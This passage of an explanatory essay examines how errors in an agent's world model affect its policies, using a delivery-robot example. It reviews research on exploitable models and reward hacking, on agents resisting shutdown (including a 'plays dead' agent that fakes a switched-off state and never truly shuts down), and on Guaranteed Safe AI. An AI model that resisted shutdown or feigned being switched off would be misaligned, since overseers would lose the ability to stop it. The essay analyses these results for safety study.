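The stability radius concerns only whether the nominal best policy stays best. Designers also use a model to compare other policies, for example when a training algorithm improves a policy step by step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a model gets all such comparisons right. It calls two sets of transition probabilities exploitable if some policy π is better than another policy π′ under one set and worse under the other. This follows Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of reward hacking, in which two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders.

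In the original delivery example, with no penalty for the ditch, suppose the robot can either ring at the gate, which works with probability 0.8, or knock, which works with probability 0.77. In the nominal model, taking the road and ringing is worth 62.6, and taking the bridge and knocking is worth 62.4. If p is really 0.91, the second policy is worth 63.1, which makes it better than the first. A planner that finds the best policy would still make the same choice, because taking the bridge and ringing is best in both cases.

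The paper proves that reversals are practically unavoidable when the set of policies contains some policy that gives every action a positive probability, together with all small variations of it. Any two models then rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. At any policy, each model has a direction of change that improves the value fastest. If these directions differ, some small change improves the policy in one model and makes it worse in the other, which gives a reversed pair. To avoid this, the directions must agree at every policy in the set. Values are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement on a small set extends to all policies, and the two models then rank all policies the same way. Considering only good policies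 doesn't rule out reversed pairs, because the result also holds for the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the optimum.

Finite sets of policies are less of a problem than the paper's discussion suggests. The paper looks for models that rank some policies differently without reversing any pair, and shows that such models don't always exist. Its counterexample is a task with three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, so a planner would rank them correctly with any model. More generally, if no two policies in a finite set have the same true value, a sufficiently accurate model ranks them all correctly, because values change continuously with the probabilities.

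Small reversals rarely matter, so the paper also defines a weaker condition. Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies and each prefers its own choice by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, and models whose rows differ by at most δ in total variation distance, the longest effective horizon H that rules this out satisfies

(H − 1)(H − ε) = ε/δ

The paper calls this H the safe horizon. The formula comes from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma. If one policy is better by more than ε in one model, and a second policy is better by more than ε in the other, then the value of at least one of them must differ by more than ε between the models. Such reversals are therefore impossible if every policy's value differs by no more than ε. The table shows the error this allows when ε is a tenth of the largest possible value.

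| Effective horizon | ε | Largest error allowed in any row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.00011 |

Meeting this condition doesn't limit regret to ε. If π is better than π′ by a tiny amount in the nominal model but worse by 1.5ε in the true world, the pair doesn't count as ε-exploitable, because only one of the differences is large enough. The same lemma limits regret to 2ε.

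The bound is tight, and the example that proves this also involves a missing transition. It resembles Lobel and Parr's pair of two-state worlds, except that the agent has two actions in the rewarding state. In one model, only the second action risks ending the rewards, and in the other, only the first does. Each model therefore assigns probability zero to the failure that makes its optimal action the wrong choice in the other model.

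Typical errors do less damage than the bound allows. For two exploitable pairs of models with a horizon of 10, the largest reversals in the family of policies the paper plots were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with bounds of 8.79 and 8.52.

The safe horizon requires the same accuracy in every row, even one that no sensible policy uses. In the original delivery example, ruling out reversals larger than the bridge's lead of 2.2 would require every row to be accurate to within 0.00024. Measuring p that precisely would take about six million crossings. The stability radius allows much larger errors because it covers only one policy and assumes the rest of the model is correct, including its zero probabilities. A region ranking is therefore useful for deciding what to check first, but it doesn't guarantee that the model is safe to use when searching for new policies.

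### Harm that the reward leaves out

A policy can be insensitive to errors and still be harmful. In the version with the large ditch penalty, suppose the robot cannot fall in from the road, but each attempt on the road has a 0.01 probability of scratching a parked car. If the reward ignores scratches, they don't affect the best policy. The robot makes 1/q attempts on average, so it causes 0.025 scratches per delivery run when q is 0.4. If q is really 0.2, it makes twice as many attempts and causes twice as many scratches. The road is still the best route, so a sensitivity analysis of the policy does not reveal the extra damage.

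If the planner replaces the reward with the number of scratches, the same formulas can measure harm. It may be better to leave out the discount factor, since a scratch next week is as bad as one today.

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies a more serious harm, an AI agent resisting shutdown. The paper treats this as a crucial form of power-seeking because an agent that can't act has no power. It marks some states as safe, such as being switched off, and assumes that the agent can't leave them. It calls an MDP safe if every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average from any starting state.

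They prove that this property survives a sufficiently small change to the MDP. In the changed MDP, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average. They measure the change with a bisimulation metric, which treats two states as close if every action brings similar rewards and leads to similar distributions over next states. These distributions are compared using the same metric, so how close two states are depends on the whole future. The changed MDP can have more states than the original.

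The theorem requires that no state outside the safe set be almost indistinguishable from a safe one. Gunter and colleagues show why with an agent that "plays dead". They add a state that resembles being switched off, except that one action gives the agent a small chance of leaving. They then redirect every transition that used to end in shutdown to this new state. However small this change is, no nearly optimal policy ever reaches a safe state again.

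The robot in the delivery example might finish in a dock that it supposedly can't leave, when in fact it can try to leave at every step and gets back to the start with probability 0.001. The dock would then be worth about 0.6 instead of 0, so an analysis of value would show little difference. But the robot would never shut down for good, because it would go back to work after sitting still for 1,000 steps on average. The value changes so little because discounting makes rewards that far ahead almost worthless, while the definition of shutdown covers all of the future.

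Gunter and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their result. The changes it allows may be extremely small, and the bisimulation distance takes a lot of computation for large models. Their definition of safety is also weak. An agent can resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe, and adding a small chance of shutdown to every action makes any MDP safe in this sense. Finally, the theorem transfers safety from one MDP to another, so someone must first show that the original is safe.

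A second result covers a fixed policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with its inputs, as a language model's do. For small enough changes to the environment, it limits how fast the probability of eventually shutting down can fall. The limit depends on how long the agent typically takes to shut down. For example, if there is one safe state and the chance that the agent has not yet reached it shrinks by 10% per step in the long run, a total change of 0.001 lowers the probability by less than 0.11. The total is the sum of all the changes in transition probabilities, plus a term for changes in the inputs. If each of a thousand rows had 0.001 of its probability on the wrong outcomes, the total would be 2, which is too large for the limit to be informative.

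### What a capable agent has to know

A robot may need very little knowledge to do one task. If it takes the bridge, an observer learns only that it treats the bridge as the better route, which is consistent with many values of p and q. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent must know if it can pursue many different goals.

Their goals consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − f times the best possible, where f is its failure rate. They prove that the agent's choices then determine every transition probability P in the environment up to an error of at most

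√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) )

The proof estimates the probability that action a in state s leads to s′ from the agent's choices between two goals. Both goals require taking a in s many times. One succeeds if at most k of these attempts lead to s′, and the other if more than k do. A competent agent pursues the goal that is more likely to succeed, and its first action shows which one it chose. The value of k at which its choice switches shows roughly how often s′ occurs.

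For a perfect agent, the error limit for a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.030, the stability radius of p, when n is 201. At the same n, the limit for a probability of 0.001 is 0.0032, about three times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very good at long tasks without having learned that a rare transition exists, as Richens and colleagues point out. Longer goals or lower failure rates require the agent to know rarer transitions, and the error limit for a probability of 0.001 only drops to 0.001 when n is about 2,000.

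The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, because the proof requires the agent to repeat the same transition many times. This assumption rules out the ditch and any other irreversible accident. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a capable agent knows the probabilities of accidents it can't recover from, which are often the most important ones for safety.

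In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on random experience and recovered the transition probabilities from their choices. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's conditions didn't hold. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals. But Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal.

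*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The guaranteed accuracy is lower than for agents that don't randomize. For goals of up to 201 sub-goals, a failure rate of 10% and a probability of 0.9, the error limit is 0.054 instead of 0.032. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomize, the probabilities can be recovered with much simpler goals, each offering a choice between only two sequences.

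The theorem also covers agents that can't see what state they are in, which Cifuentes calls "somewhat counterintuitive". It holds because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent has to know the probabilities to choose the likelier goal, even if it can't tell afterwards whether it succeeded. If the goals referred only to observations, the agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

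An agent needs more knowledge to adapt to a changed environment than to pursue new goals in the same one. In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with limited regret under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which also represents what causes what.

These results weaken the hopeful argument for general agents. Whether a transition matters depends on the goal, and for every transition, the proof includes a goal that depends on it. A region that doesn't matter for delivering parcels may be decisive for the next task, so a ranking of transitions for one reward isn't enough to conclude that the agent can ignore the low-ranked ones.

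Richens and colleagues suggest that if a capable agent's choices encode an accurate model of its environment, people could extract that model and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. But its relative error would be largest for rare transitions, so people would still need other evidence about rare accidents.

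### Guarantees that rest on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes building AI systems with three components. A world model describes how the system affects its environment, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification in that model. The assurance can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

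Critics doubt that anyone can meet this condition. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather work directly on identifying the threats. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades. He is very sceptical that it will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats, partly because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules.

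Defenders have responded in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and in online comments. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. The commenter also said that physicists have a complete formal understanding of the laws that govern everyday matter. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, someone who co-wrote the original proposal called formal verification "critically important for AI safety" and blamed the old dismissive attitude towards it for decades of disastrous consequences.

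The reply about physics is weaker than the reply about design. Knowing the laws that govern every atom in a bridge doesn't give the probability that it holds, which also depends on its hidden cracks and yesterday's traffic. But engineers who build the environment as well as the agent can remove many transitions instead of estimating them, for example by putting a fence along the ditch.

If every row may be off by δ, the true probability of harm for a plan with T steps can exceed the modelled one by up to 1 − (1 − δ)^T. For example, suppose a verifier proves that the modelled probability of harm over 100 steps is at most one in a million. If every row may be off by 0.001, the true probability could be as high as 9.5%. To keep the added risk to one in a million, every row would have to be accurate to about one part in a hundred million.

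This supports the critics as long as an error in any row could lead to harm. But if only two of the 100 steps use such rows, the added risk is at most 0.2%, and engineers can concentrate on making those two rows more accurate. Sensitivity analysis helps the defenders by identifying those rows, but it can't show that the other 98 steps have no missing route to harm, which is the critics' main point. Confidence intervals and shields, which allow for errors in the probabilities of known transitions, can't show this either.

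The argument for concentrating on designed environments also applies to where researchers test such guarantees. *Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ammann's thesis document for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, gave its original aim in 2024 as showing that frontier AI can be useful in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. The programme now aims to use AI agents to model and verify critical software and the physical systems it controls. ARIA (2025) said it chose this focus partly to have an impact sooner and partly because feedback is faster in information technology. It also cited an earlier US defence programme that had used formal verification to make software meaningfully secure. Another advantage of software is that its designers can often list every permitted transition, though not every hardware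 fault or user error.

### What an assessor could ask for

An outside assessor judging whether an agent's model is good enough could ask its developers for the following. The examples use the delivery robot with the expensive ditch.

- **The regions they perturbed, and the range for each.** The developers should explain the shared cause behind each region and say whether each range comes from data, from expert judgement or from a round number. A region they never perturbed is a gap in the evidence, even if they had good reasons to think it harmless.
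- **The distance to a change of policy, next to the likely error.** The road stays best until p reaches 0.990, a distance of 0.090. With a true p that high, the robot would fail two or more of 20 crossings less than 2% of the time, so its record of two failures is fairly strong evidence for avoiding the bridge.
- **The outcomes with probability zero.** For each one, the assessor needs to know whether it is physically impossible, absent from the data or just missing from the model. The developers should also estimate what it would cost and how often it would have to happen to change the decision.
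- **Changes in several regions together.** If q is 0.2, the road is still worth 51.4. If the road has a 2% chance of ending in the ditch, it is worth 22.6. With both errors, it is worth −12.1 and the robot should stay at home.
- **Harm under the same changes, measured separately from reward.** If the owner accepts at most 0.03 scratched cars per delivery run, q must be at least 0.33. An error of 0.067 in q is then enough to break the limit, although no error in q alone changes the best route.
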